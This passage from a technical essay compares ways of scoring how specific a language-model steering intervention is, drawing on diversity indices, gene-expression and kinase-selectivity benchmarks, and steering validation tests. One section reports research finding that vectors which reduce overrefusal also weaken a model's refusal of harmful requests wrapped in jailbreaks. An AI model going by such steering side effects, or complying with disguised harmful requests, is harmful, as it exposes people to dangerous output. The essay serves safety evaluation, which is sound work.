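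The differences are much larger for long lists. Friedman and Dieng compared samples of 2,500 molecules from several generative models. Two of the models had Vendi scores of 251 and 537 but almost the same average dissimilarity, 0.871 and 0.873, which corresponds to Leinster-Cobbold numbers of about 7.8 and 7.9 at order 2. Someone who reads "effective number" without knowing which formula produced it could therefore be wrong by a factor of 50. After looking at 250 molecules from the model with the lower Vendi score, Friedman and Dieng concluded that the Vendi score was more accurate than average dissimilarity.

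Unlike the Leinster-Cobbold measure, the Vendi score requires a similarity matrix with no negative eigenvalues, since a negative number has no real logarithm. Cosine similarities always meet this condition, but people's ratings may not. If people rate "dog" and "pet" at 0.9, "cat" and "pet" at 0.9, and "dog" and "cat" at 0.3, one eigenvalue is negative and the score is undefined. With the other two ratings at 0.9, "dog" and "cat" would need a rating of at least 0.62.

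The score also does not always fall when concepts become more similar. Pasarkar and Dieng list this property as an axiom and write that the Vendi scores satisfy the same axioms as the Hill numbers, but three equally affected concepts are enough for a counterexample at order 1, with "pet" having a similarity of 0.7 to both "dog" and "cat".

| Similarity of "dog" and "cat" | Vendi, order 1 | Leinster-Cobbold, order 1 |
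|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.93 | 1.57 |
| 0.3 | 2.07 | 1.41 |

The Vendi score rises because it depends on the number of independent directions. When "dog" and "cat" are unrelated, "pet" is almost exactly a blend of the two, so the three concepts cover little more than two directions. When "dog" and "cat" overlap, a blend of them no longer accounts for "pet" as well, so the concepts extend further into a third direction. The formula with squared similarities shows that the problem can't arise at order 2 if no similarity is negative.

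For a specificity score, the Leinster-Cobbold measure of order 2 seems the better default. It works with any similarity table with values from 0 to 1, a side effect can't improve the score by being further from the other affected concepts, and the measure can be explained as an average over pairs. The Vendi score is more useful to a researcher who has concept directions and wants to know how many independent things an intervention changed. In that case, a vector that changes colour and shape separately has more effects than one that always changes them together.

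### Giving the target's share credit for related concepts

Both measures are symmetric, so they don't depend on which concept was the target. A dog vector that changes only "puppy" has a perfect score of 1 on either. Fortunately, the calculation has already produced a number that does depend on the target, namely the target's own ordinariness:

(Zp)_t = p_t + Σ_{j≠t} Z_tj p_j.

Leinster and Cobbold describe the same quantity in ecology as the relative abundance of species similar to a given one. For an intervention, it is a similarity-weighted target share: the target's own share plus the share of each side effect multiplied by its similarity to the target. If all concepts are unrelated, it equals the target share, p_t.

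| Profile (target "dog") | Target share | Leinster-Cobbold, order 2 | Similarity-weighted target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near pair | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Distant pair | 0.50 | 1.90 | 0.525 |
| Close five | 0.20 | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Only "puppy" changes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Only "tax law" changes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The weighted share distinguishes the near pair from the distant pair, which the target share can't do. Unlike the effective number, it also distinguishes a near miss from a complete miss. One minus the weighted share is the average dissimilarity between the target and a randomly picked piece of the effect. For the dog vector with ten affected concepts and a similarity of 0.5 within groups, the weighted share is 0.715, compared with a target share of 0.60.

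The row for "puppy" shows a drawback of this score. That vector didn't change "dog" at all, yet it scores 0.90, well above the distant pair, which put half of its effect on "dog". Whether this is right depends on whether the researcher wanted the model to talk about dogs in general or wanted that concept in particular, and on whether side effects on similar concepts should count less at all. Reporting p_t next to (Zp)_t shows how much of the score comes from the target itself. In the near pair, 0.50 of the 0.95 comes from the target and 0.45 from "puppy". In the last two rows, none of the score comes from the target.

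A high background level of similarity also inflates the weighted share. If every concept on the list has a similarity of at least 0.3 to "dog", an intervention that doesn't affect "dog" at all still scores 0.3 or more. Researchers can check for this by finding the lowest possible score, which is the smallest entry in the target's row of Z.

The shares are based on absolute effects, so the direction of the changes has to be checked separately. A vector that raises "dog" and lowers "puppy" by the same amount has the same weighted share, 0.95, as one that raises both by that amount. But the first vector moves the two concepts in opposite directions, which is not a harmless by-product of talking more about dogs. A researcher who gives side effects credit for being close to the target could limit that credit to concepts that move in the same direction as the target.

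## Choosing the similarities, and when a nearby side effect matters most

The vector that changed only "dog" and "puppy" scored well in the last section because those two concepts had an invented similarity of 0.9. In practice, researchers need a source for the similarities. They also need a reason to think that side effects on similar concepts do less harm, because in some safety-critical cases they do more.

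### Where the similarities can come from

Ecologists fill in the similarity matrix using information such as shared genes, shared traits or positions in a taxonomy. For concepts, the main candidates are text embeddings, human taxonomies, directions inside the model, and how often the concepts appear together in the model's unsteered output.

A researcher can measure similarity with text embeddings by converting each concept's name or description into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. This assumes that concepts are alike if people write about them in similar ways. The method takes little compute and doesn't depend on the steered model. But opposites such as "rude" and "polite" appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings can be close together. A politeness vector that made a model ruder would then count as only slightly off target.

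A taxonomy assumes that someone has already grouped the concepts in a way that suits the task. In an example from Leinster, two species have a similarity of 0.8 if they belong to the same genus, 0.5 if they share only a family, and 0 otherwise. Chen and Grinfeld point out that a matrix built from a taxonomic tree is always *ultrametric*, which means that for any three concepts

Z_ik ≥ min(Z_ij, Z_jk).

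A tree can't place "pet" close to two animals that are far apart. If "pet" has a similarity of 0.8 to both "dog" and "goldfish" in the tree, then "dog" and "goldfish" must have a similarity of at least 0.8 to each other.

Lists of traits avoid this restriction. In one version that Leinster describes, the similarity between two species is the fraction of listed traits on which they agree, including traits that both lack. Counting shared absences can make unrelated concepts look alike. If "dog" and "tax law" each have five of 100 traits and none in common, they agree on the 90 traits that both lack, so their similarity is 0.90.

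Other measures come from the steered model itself, such as the cosine between two concept directions. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) steered the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 by adjusting 256 neurons per concept. They compared the neuron sets of 150 concepts by the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Using this index, they grouped 135 of the concepts into 26 clusters, most of which had a clear theme, such as science or informal speech, so the overlap partly reflects meaning. But 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets. Two sets that share only those 81 have an index of 81/431, or 0.19, so even unrelated concepts can have a similarity well above zero.

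Similarities from inside the model also have a deeper problem, which is circularity. Overlapping directions are one cause of side effects, so the same overlap would both cause a side effect and excuse it. Suppose that a model's directions for "dog" and "tax law" have a cosine of c, and that a dog vector changes "tax law" by c for every unit by which it changes "dog". The target share is then 1/(1 + c). If the researcher also uses c as the similarity, the similarity-weighted target share is

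(1 + c²)/(1 + c).

| Cosine of "dog" and "tax law" | Target share | Similarity-weighted target share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

As the two directions get closer, the weighted share first falls and then rises. A model whose directions nearly coincide gets the same score as one whose directions are almost at right angles, even though nearly half of the effect in the first model falls on tax law.

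Basing the similarities on co-occurrence assumes that a side effect is harmless if the two concepts usually appear together. That seems reasonable for a dog vector that also makes the model mention walks. But if a model often mentions crime when it mentions a certain nationality, a vector that strengthens this association would also count as harmless.

Co-occurrence also does little to predict which behaviours affect each other under steering. Ong and colleagues identified pairs of behaviours for which, in unsteered text, when one scored high, the other scored low at least 95% of the time. These pairs accounted for 12 to 17% of the significant side effects, depending on the model, and for almost exactly the same percentage of all pairs.

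Similarities from text embeddings or a taxonomy seem safer than similarities from the model itself, because a model that wrongly represents two concepts as similar would make a side effect on one of them look minor. Two reasonable similarity matrices may still rank the same vectors differently. Leinster calls this "a feature, not a bug", since a community can become more diverse genetically while becoming less diverse in form. Similarly, a vector's side effects may be close to the target concept in a taxonomy but far from it in the model, and a researcher would want to know both.

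### Whether the matrix has to be symmetric

Similarity may depend on the direction of the comparison. Someone who asked for text about dogs would probably accept text about puppies, but someone who asked for text about puppies might not accept text about adult dogs. Let Z_ij be how well text about concept j can substitute for text about concept i, and suppose it is 0.9 when "puppy" substitutes for "dog" and 0.4 for the reverse.

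The formula for similarity-sensitive diversity allows asymmetric similarities. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) requires only that no similarity be negative and that each species have a positive similarity to itself. But the theorem that each list has a single worst possible score requires symmetry.

At order 2, asymmetry in the similarities has no effect on the score. The average similarity includes every pair twice, once in each direction, so only the mean of Z_ij and Z_ji matters. If a vector affects "dog" and "puppy" equally, the effective number is 1.21 whether the two similarities are 0.9 and 0.4 or both 0.65.

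Direction does affect the similarity-weighted target share, because its formula uses only the target's row of the matrix. The same profile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if the target is "dog", but only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 if the target is "puppy". This seems right, because a researcher targeting "puppy" has more reason to be disappointed.

### How far the result depends on scale

Even when two researchers agree about which concepts are closest, they may disagree about how much a given closeness should count. Recall the vector that affects "dog", "puppy", "kennel", "leash" and "barking" equally, and the one that affects only "dog" and "tax law", which have a similarity of 0.05. If any two of the five dog-related concepts have a similarity of s, their effective number is

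5/(1 + 4s).

The vector that affects "dog" and "tax law" has an effective number of 1.90, and the vector with five related effects has the same number when s is about 0.41. The vector with five related effects looks more specific than the other above that value and less specific below it. The ranking by similarity-weighted target share reverses at the same point, because that is where 0.2 + 0.8s equals 0.525.

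Many matrices start from distances instead of similarities. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives the usual conversion,

Z_ij = e^(−u d_ij),

where d_ij is the distance between two concepts and u is a scaling factor that the researcher is free to choose. The next table uses a distance of 0.1 between any two of the dog-related concepts and 3 between "dog" and "tax law".

| Scaling factor u | Similarity of dog-related concepts | Similarity of "dog" and "tax law" | Effective number, five related concepts | Effective number, "dog" and "tax law" |
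|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

The ranking reverses when u is just below 10, although the distances do not change. At the smallest value of u, both vectors look almost perfectly specific.

Converting cosines to a scale from 0 to 1 also involves a choice, such as whether to set negative values to zero or use (1 + cosine)/2. If two directions are at right angles, the first method gives a similarity of 0 and the second gives 0.5, so the second would count two equally affected, unrelated concepts as only 1.33 concepts.

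Leinster suggests a more intuitive way to set the scale. The researcher decides how many concepts an equal mixture of two should count as, and calculates the similarity from that number, d:

z = 2/d − 1.

For example, if "dog" and "puppy" together should count as 1.2 concepts, their similarity is 0.67. The turning point, a similarity of 0.41, corresponds to about 1.42 concepts. Someone who thinks any two of the five dog-related concepts count as more than that should prefer the vector that affects tax law. It is better to make this judgement before seeing the results, and then check whether the ranking stays the same at somewhat higher and lower similarities.

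### Whether side effects fall on similar concepts

One argument for discounting side effects on neighbouring concepts is that they are hard to avoid. If so, side effects should fall mainly on concepts similar to the target. The evidence for this is weak in language models and stronger in image generators.

Ong and colleagues tried to predict each side effect from the cosine between the two steering directions. For behaviours left out of the fitting, the plain cosine explained 6% of the variation in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B. They also tried several variants, and the best measure for each model explained between 19 and 23%. That measure was the plain cosine for Qwen and, for the Gemma models, a variant that corrected for all the directions tending to point broadly the same way. A researcher would therefore have to measure the side effects first to find out which similarity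 to use.

No symmetric measure could have predicted all of the effects, because it makes the same prediction in both directions. In 18 to 26% of mutually affected pairs, such as thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure, the effects in the two directions have opposite signs. These signs were consistent across prompts. When Ong and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts at random into two halves, both halves gave the original signs for 95 to 100% of those pairs.

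Other shortcuts were no better at predicting side effects. Similarity between the written descriptions of the behaviours had a rank correlation of only 0.07 to 0.10 with the measured side effects. Ong and colleagues found that a low cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction was no evidence that the vector would leave refusal unchanged, although some researchers use this cosine to check a vector's safety.

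The size of the effects depended more on which behaviour was measured. Differences between the measured behaviours alone explained 34 to 49% of the variation in effect size, while differences between the steered behaviours explained only 5 to 15%. Some behaviours evidently change easily regardless of which behaviour is steered.

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, found something similar with a different kind of intervention on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts, at every layer. For each of nine concepts, they found the experts that its words used most often, routed other text through those experts, and measured how much the log-odds of all nine concepts' words changed compared with a random path.

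| Path promoted | Change in its own words | Change in religion words |
|---|---|---|
| religion | +2.59 | +2.59 |
| law | +0.55 | +0.70 |
| nature | −0.40 | +1.67 |

The money path was also specific, and raised money words by 1.16. But the nature path made nature words less likely and religion words much more likely. Agreement between two concepts' paths did not predict these side effects. The experiment covered only nine concepts, and the paths shifted probabilities but hardly changed the text the model wrote.

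In image generators, by contrast, removing a concept often does harm similar ones. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended*, tested five methods for removing a concept from Stable Diffusion. They removed "cat", for example, and then asked for images of tigers and cheetahs. Across ten such removals, a classifier's accuracy on the similar objects fell from 85% to between 64 and 66% with four of the methods. The fifth, UCE, was more specific, keeping accuracy at 83%, but it was less effective, since the classifier still recognized the removed object in 42% of its images, compared with 8 to 25% for the other methods.

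*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes the damage from removing one concept as "sparse and localized". The two exceptions were "Bell Cote" and "Oboe", which deteriorated no matter which concept the researchers removed. They resemble the easily changed behaviours in Ong and colleagues' data.

The intended effect can also weaken with distance from the target. According to *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), removal methods worked on the target and its closest variants but often missed more distant ones, such as combinations of the target with other words. The two methods that did relatively well still left the variants recognizable 23 to 25% of the time.

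The difference between the two kinds of model may come from what researchers measured. Cats and tigers look alike, so a method that damages a model's ability to draw one may easily damage its ability to draw the other. Thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure are habits of response and don't share an appearance. The difference may also arise because removing a concept is a different operation from adding more of one. Whatever the cause, a researcher can't assume that the neighbours are the only concepts at risk.

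A similarity matrix can still be useful despite these findings, because it can express how much a side effect matters without predicting where side effects will fall. But the findings weaken the excuse that a side effect on a neighbouring concept was unavoidable.

### When the nearby concept is the one to protect

The strongest reason not to discount nearby side effects is that people may most need to preserve the related behaviour. Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three parts for this reason. *General specificity* means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, such as mathematics. *Control specificity* means that it preserves properties closely related to the target. *Robustness specificity* means that it still preserves those related properties when the prompts change, as in an adversarial attack. Goyal and Daumé applied the scheme to overrefusal and to answers that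 ignore a supplied text.

| | Overrefusal | Ignoring a supplied text |
|---|---|---|
| Intended change | Answer harmless requests that look harmful | Follow the text when it contradicts the model's memory |
| Control specificity | Still refuse harmful requests | Still answer correctly from memory when there is no text |
| Robustness specificity | Still refuse them when a jailbreak accompanies them | Still answer correctly when the prompt contains a distracting text |

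They tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The methods mostly preserved general abilities. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, safety on plainly harmful requests was 0.97 before steering, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the methods changed it by between −0.10 and +0.01. When the researchers put jailbreaks in front of the harmful requests, safety was 0.55 before steering and fell by 0.19 to 0.30. Safety under jailbreaks fell by at least 0.05 in all 20 combinations of method and model, even though the methods had explicit instructions or training examples to preserve proper refusal. The second problem showed a similar pattern.

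Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that harmful requests with a jailbreak produce activations close to those of harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model comply with harmless requests also makes it comply with disguised harmful ones. If the similarity matrix were based on those activations, the two kinds of compliance would count as nearly the same, and the index would barely penalize the most dangerous side effect in the study.

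Earlier work seldom looked for such effects. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve steering methods and benchmarks. Eight tested fluency or general performance in some way. Only two tested related properties, one of them partially, and none tested whether those properties held when the prompts changed.

Tests on distant concepts alone can also make an intervention look more specific than it is. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, studied how an image classifier chooses between two classes, such as "beagle" and "English foxhound". They found the visual concepts that most influenced the difference between the two classes' scores, altered the top two, and compared the change in that difference with the change in a broader one, such as dogs against everything else:

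specificity = change between the two classes / (change between the two classes + change in the broader contrast).

A score of 0.5 means both differences changed equally. If the difference between beagles and foxhounds changed by 1 point and the difference between dogs and everything else by 3, the score would be 0.25. Visser and colleagues found low scores for beagles and foxhounds when the broader contrast was about dogs or carnivores, because the concepts that separate the two breeds are also evidence that the animal is a dog. Scores tended to rise when they replaced the foxhound with a more distant class, and when they made the broader contrast more general.

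The pattern held across 12 starting classes from many parts of the hierarchy, though all in one classifier. Replacing the foxhound can change which two concepts are altered, so the intervention itself may differ. The score still rises when the broader contrast is made more general, and this second comparison is cleaner because it changes only the test.

### Discounting, costs and separate figures

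A researcher can discount nearby side effects, assign every side effect a penalty, or report near and far effects separately. For example, two hypothetical vectors that reduce overrefusal each change the target by 1.6 points and one other behaviour by 0.4 points. Vector A makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and vector B makes it use more analogies. Refusing harmful requests has an assumed similarity of 0.9 to the target, and using analogies has an assumed similarity of 0.

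| Measure | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| Target share | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Similarity-weighted target share | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Cost, at 10 per point for lost refusals and 1 for analogies | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Near share | 0.20 | 0 |
| Far share | 0 | 0.20 |

Discounting makes vector A look almost perfect, although most people would choose vector B. A discount makes sense only if the nearby concept is an acceptable substitute for the target, as "puppy" may be for "dog". Researchers should decide this for each concept separately, because no general measure of similarity can distinguish an acceptable substitute from a dangerous one.

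The cost in the table is the sum of the off-target effects, each multiplied by a cost per point:

total cost = Σ_{j≠t} c_j × |effect on j|.

A harm-weighted measure uses effects in their original units, because the harm depends on how much a behaviour changes, not on its share of the total. The weights can also depend on direction, so that a fall in proper refusals counts as more harmful than a rise. Somebody has to set these weights, and people will disagree about them, but rough weights are sometimes enough to compare two vectors. For example, if vector B changed analogies by 0.8 points instead of 0.4, vector A would still be worse as long as losing a point of refusal is more than twice as harmful as a one-point change in analogies.

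Reporting separate shares for the target, nearby concepts and everything else requires the fewest assumptions. For the dog vector with ten affected concepts, the target's share is 0.60, the other animals' share is 0.23 and the share of everything else is 0.17. A reader who assigns the other animals a similarity of z to the target, and everything else a similarity of zero, gets a similarity-weighted target share of 0.60 + 0.23z. A reader who thinks side effects on nearby concepts are especially bad can instead subtract part of the other animals' share.

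Because most lists contain more far concepts than near ones, it helps to report the average share per concept as well as the total. The three other animals average 0.077, and the six remaining concepts average 0.028. Their totals, 0.23 and 0.17, make the difference look much smaller.

Separate figures for near and far concepts seem the best default, with extra weight on side effects that are clearly worse than others. The researcher has to decide which concepts count as near, preferably before measuring anything. Amara and colleagues took their groups of related concepts from language models and an existing image taxonomy, then dropped any that image generators consistently struggled to draw before a removal. For a safety-critical target, the near group should also include the behaviours that must survive, however similar to the target they measure.

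Those behaviours need testing on difficult prompts as well as ordinary ones. In the smallest model Goyal and Daumé tested, from the Gemma family, all five methods slightly improved safety on plainly harmful requests but made it worse on jailbreaks.

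## Checking that a score works

Every score described so far gives a number for almost any profile, so a plausible number is no evidence that the score measures specificity. Researchers can test a score on profiles whose correct result is known, or compare it with facts not used to calculate it. Geneticists and drug researchers have tested their specificity indices on real data, and some of their lessons apply to interventions.

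### Nine indices for gene expression

*A benchmark of gene expression tissue-specificity metrics* (Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi, 2016) compared nine indices using data from 27 human and 22 mouse tissues. Tau, the Gini index, entropy, the largest share and a simple count of tissues each describe a gene's whole profile. The other four score each tissue separately, and the benchmark used each gene's highest score. It rescaled the results to run from 0, for a gene equally active in every tissue, to 1, for a gene active in only one.

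In one study of gene expression, a good index had to give similar results on all 27 human tissues and on random sets of five. It also had to give the same gene similar scores in humans and mice, and to change little with how the data were normalised. Genes with specialised jobs, such as making sperm, had to score higher than genes that every cell needs.

Tau performed best overall. When calculated on sets of five tissues, tau, the Gini index, the count and entropy each had an average correlation above 0.4 with their results on the full set, compared with less than 0.2 for the largest share. Eight of the nine indices gave similar results for humans and mice, with correlations above 0.69. Only tau scored more of the specialised genes near 1 than near 0. The Gini index performed similarly to tau and found many specific genes that the other indices missed.

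Part of tau's lead comes from its scale. For a fixed list of tissues, tau and the largest share rank genes in the same order. The benchmark's figures fit the formula that links the two, with genes that had a tau of 0.85 to 0.95 having a largest share of 0.20 to 0.43. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi used the same cutoff for every index, calling a gene specific if it scored above 0.8. For 27 tissues, a largest share of 0.8 corresponds to a tau of 0.99, so the cutoff was much stricter for the largest share than for tau.

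Golomb, Yoles and colleagues (2026), in *An information content principle explains regulatory patterns of gene expression*, found a rank correlation of 0.98 between tau and the Gini index across about 18,000 human genes. But two indices can agree because they leave out the same information, and both of these leave out how closely related the tissues are. For example, the genes ZNF101 and DUSP10 both have a tau of about 0.5. ZNF101 is most active in lymph nodes, tonsils and the thymus, which all belong to the immune system. DUSP10 is most active in the liver, pancreas, skeletal muscle and bone marrow, which have little in common.

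To separate such genes, Golomb and colleagues arranged cell types in a tree by similarity and counted the fewest changes in activity along its branches that could produce each gene's pattern. The count is 17 for ZNF101 and 45 for DUSP10. They also checked the counts against independent data. Among genes with an intermediate tau, those with high counts had more regulatory elements, the stretches of DNA that control when a gene is active. Researchers who use a similarity-sensitive score for interventions need a similar check, because a score that separates near from distant side effects is useful only if the difference matters for something else.

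### Four scores for kinase inhibitors

Drug researchers commonly use four scores for how selectively a drug blocks kinases:

- The hit-count score is the fraction of tested kinases that the drug binds more strongly than some cutoff.
- The Gini score is the Gini index of the percentages by which one dose of the drug inhibits each kinase.
- The partition index is one kinase's share of the total binding strength. Researchers usually choose the kinase that the drug binds most strongly, which makes it the largest share.
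- The selectivity entropy is the Shannon entropy of all the shares of binding strength.

*A theoretical entropy score as a single value to express inhibitor selectivity* (Uitdehaag and Zaman, 2011) proposed the entropy score. In one of its examples, drug A binds one kinase strongly and ten others a tenth as strongly, while drug B binds two kinases equally strongly. The partition index is 0.5 for both drugs. The entropy is lower for B (0.69) than for A (1.84), so B counts as more selective.

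The Gini score depends on the dose because inhibition cannot exceed 100%. Take a drug that binds one kinase 100 times as strongly as another:

| Dose (micromolar) | Inhibition of the first kinase | Inhibition of the second kinase | Gini score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 9% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 99% | 50% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91% | 0.02 |

The drug is the same in every row, so scores based on binding strength would not change. Steering has the same problem when the readout has a ceiling. Once a judge gives the target behaviour 4 out of 4, a stronger vector can only increase the side effects.

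Uitdehaag and Zaman compared the scores on 38 drugs and 290 kinases, and had a second laboratory measure 16 of the drugs by another method. Entropy was among the most consistent scores between laboratories. The partition index was less consistent, because an error in the strongest measurement affects the whole score. An error in the target's effect likewise affects the whole target share, so it makes sense to measure that effect especially carefully.

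Bosc, Meyer and Bonnet (2017), in *The use of novel selectivity metrics in kinase research*, found much less consistency when they compared each score's ranking of 19 drugs between two data sources. For 249 kinases, one source gave binding strengths and the other gave percentages of inhibition at a single dose. They converted the data where a formula required it. The correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.90 for the hit-count score, but only 0.25 for the partition index, 0.13 for the entropy and −0.15 for the Gini score. Bosc and colleagues think the conversion probably caused the low correlations. For interventions, this suggests that changing the readout may alter a ranking more than changing the formula does.

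Agreement between indices also varies between datasets. In Bosc and colleagues' data on 72 drugs, the Gini score was almost uncorrelated with the other scores, including the largest share. For genes, by contrast, its correlation with tau, which ranks items in the same order as the largest share, was 0.98. The formula alone may not explain this difference, because the Gini score for the drugs was calculated from converted percentages. Wang and colleagues found that most scores that ignore the intended target agreed fairly well on which of these drugs were selective.

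Bosc and colleagues concluded that no score was clearly the best, and advised researchers to use several that are not strongly correlated.

### Gaps in the list and drugs that do nothing

PI-103 scored as the most selective of Uitdehaag and Zaman's 38 drugs, with an entropy of 0.05. But it is known for blocking two proteins, and one of them, PI3-kinase, was not among the proteins tested. A steering vector can also look specific because the other concepts it affects were not tested.

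A drug that does almost nothing can also look selective. Two drugs in Bosc and colleagues' data had a perfect hit-count score of zero at a strict cutoff because they bound no kinase strongly. Drewry, Wells and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem when they chose drugs for a public research collection, described in *Progress towards a public chemogenomic set for protein kinases*. A drug from their first set had to inhibit at least one kinase by more than 90% before they considered its selectivity. It then needed a Gini score above 0.75, an entropy below 1.65 or a hit-count score below 0.02. Interventions on models need a similar minimum effect, which the researcher should set before seeing the results.

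Even a sound selectivity score may not predict success. Uitdehaag and Zaman found that marketed drugs were no more selective on average than drugs whose developers had abandoned them, although each group contained ten drugs or fewer. Most were cancer drugs, which sometimes work better when they block several kinases. Similarly, the most specific steering vector may not be the most useful.

### Feature scores and the effects of intervening

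Comparisons like these are rarer in interpretability research. Liu and Deng calculated the rank correlations among their 23 candidate scores for every feature of one sparse autoencoder. The scores formed clusters of near-duplicates, as expected, since several applied the same formula to different numbers of tokens. Five, for example, were entropies, calculated over the top 10, 25, 50 and 100 tokens and over the whole vocabulary. Reporting all five would add little to reporting one, even though it would look like five pieces of evidence.

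Correlations can show that a score is redundant, but not that it is right. Liu and Deng's ablation test gives better evidence. Removing a feature that passed all three of their chosen tests changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. For features of similar size that failed, the median change was at most 0.13.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested scores that researchers use to find features for a task. These scores measure how a feature's activation varies with the model's output on ordinary prompts. Guo and colleagues proved that data from ordinary prompts generally can't determine what an intervention will do. In one of their examples, two numbers in the activations are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first number predicts the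 output perfectly, but changing only the first number has no effect.

Guo and colleagues then compared two ways of predicting a feature's effect on the output in four models, from GPT-2 to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One used a probe fitted to ordinary prompts. The other used the model's gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in the activations. The effect calculated from the gradient was typically only 3 to 5% as large as the probe predicted, and it closely matched the measured effect of steering by a small amount. When they ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as an error.

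Small changes are easier to predict than large ones. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was far off for most features. They measured only the probability of the intended answer, so their study tests efficacy rather than specificity. On specificity, Mueller and colleagues had already found that features with high disentanglement scores often had unselective effects.

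Duan tested whether measurements made before steering could predict side effects. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of downstream features that moved ranged from 0.38 to 0.63 across the four models. The best single predictor in GPT-2-small was how close a feature's direction was to those of other features. In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, it was the size of the feature's direct effect on the output. A predictor that works well in one model therefore has to be tested again in the next.

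### Seven tests with known answers

Before scoring a real intervention, a researcher can test the score on artificial profiles. The dog vector here is the one that affects ten concepts.

| Test | Profile | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | All the effect is on "dog", the target | The best possible score for the list |
| Wrong target | All the effect is on "tax law" | The worst possible score, or close to it |
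| Random direction | Only noise, equally large for each of 67 concepts | About the same score as an even spread |
| Ineffective | The dog vector with every effect divided by 300 | No score, because the effect is too small |
| Duplicated list | The dog vector with every concept listed twice | No change |
| Padded list | The dog vector with 90 unaffected concepts added | No change |
| Near and distant pair | "dog" and "puppy", then "dog" and "tax law" | A better score for the near pair |

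The next table shows which scores pass. In the duplicated list, the two entries for a concept have a similarity of 1, and each records the whole effect.

| Test | Herfindahl, entropy, largest share | Gini | Tau | Target share | Effective number with similarity (order 2) | Similarity-weighted target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Wrong target | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass |
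| Random direction | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Ineffective | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Duplicated list | fail | pass | fail | pass, if the two "dog" entries are added | pass | pass |
| Padded list | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Near and distant pair | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Tau came first in the gene benchmark but passes only the easiest test here. In that benchmark, a gene could be specific to any tissue, so the benchmark didn't test whether a score can detect a wrong target. Tau also scores a random direction too high, as does the Gini index. Both are 0 for an even spread, but if the errors are normally distributed, pure noise on 67 concepts gives a tau of about 0.70 and a Gini index of about 0.41, compared with a Herfindahl index of only 0.02.

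Every score fails the ineffective case because dividing all the effects by 300 doesn't change their shares of the total. Researchers can fix this by setting a minimum effect on the target and reporting no score below it. *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia* gives inactive genes a tau of 0, the same value it gives genes that are equally active everywhere. Leaving tau blank for inactive genes would keep the two groups distinct.

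The similarity-weighted target share passes the other six tests. But it would fail the wrong-target test if the effect fell on "puppy" instead of "tax law", and the last test if the nearby concept were one that must not change.

If the list repeated only "dog", every score in the table would change unless the researcher averaged the repeated entries first.

These tests can also catch mistakes in calculations and code. One of Uitdehaag and Zaman's examples gives an entropy of 3.07 for a drug that binds five targets, but the entropy of five shares can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61. The correct value is 1.10. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes steering code that wrongly assumed each feature pointed the same way as its concept. In a test model where a feature pointed the opposite way, the code returned an effect of exactly 0 when the correct result was positive.

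### Controls in a real model

A researcher should also compare the real intervention with control interventions. The usual control is a random vector of the same length, but two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) instead scaled the vectors so that they all changed the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by about the same amount. They tested a vector meant to stop a model from simply agreeing with the user against three sets of 320 controls.

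| Controls | 95th percentile of the effect | Controls with a larger effect than the real vector (4.23) | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random mixtures of the model's eight main activation directions | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Vectors rebuilt after randomly swapping the two texts in each training pair | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

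The real vector has a much larger effect than the random directions, but in a space with thousands of dimensions these are almost all at right angles to it. The rebuilt vectors are a harder comparison, although many point in nearly the same direction as the real vector. The four rebuilt vectors with a larger effect than the real one all had a cosine above 0.80 with it. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the cosines between the controls and the real vector, so that readers can see what the comparison rules out.

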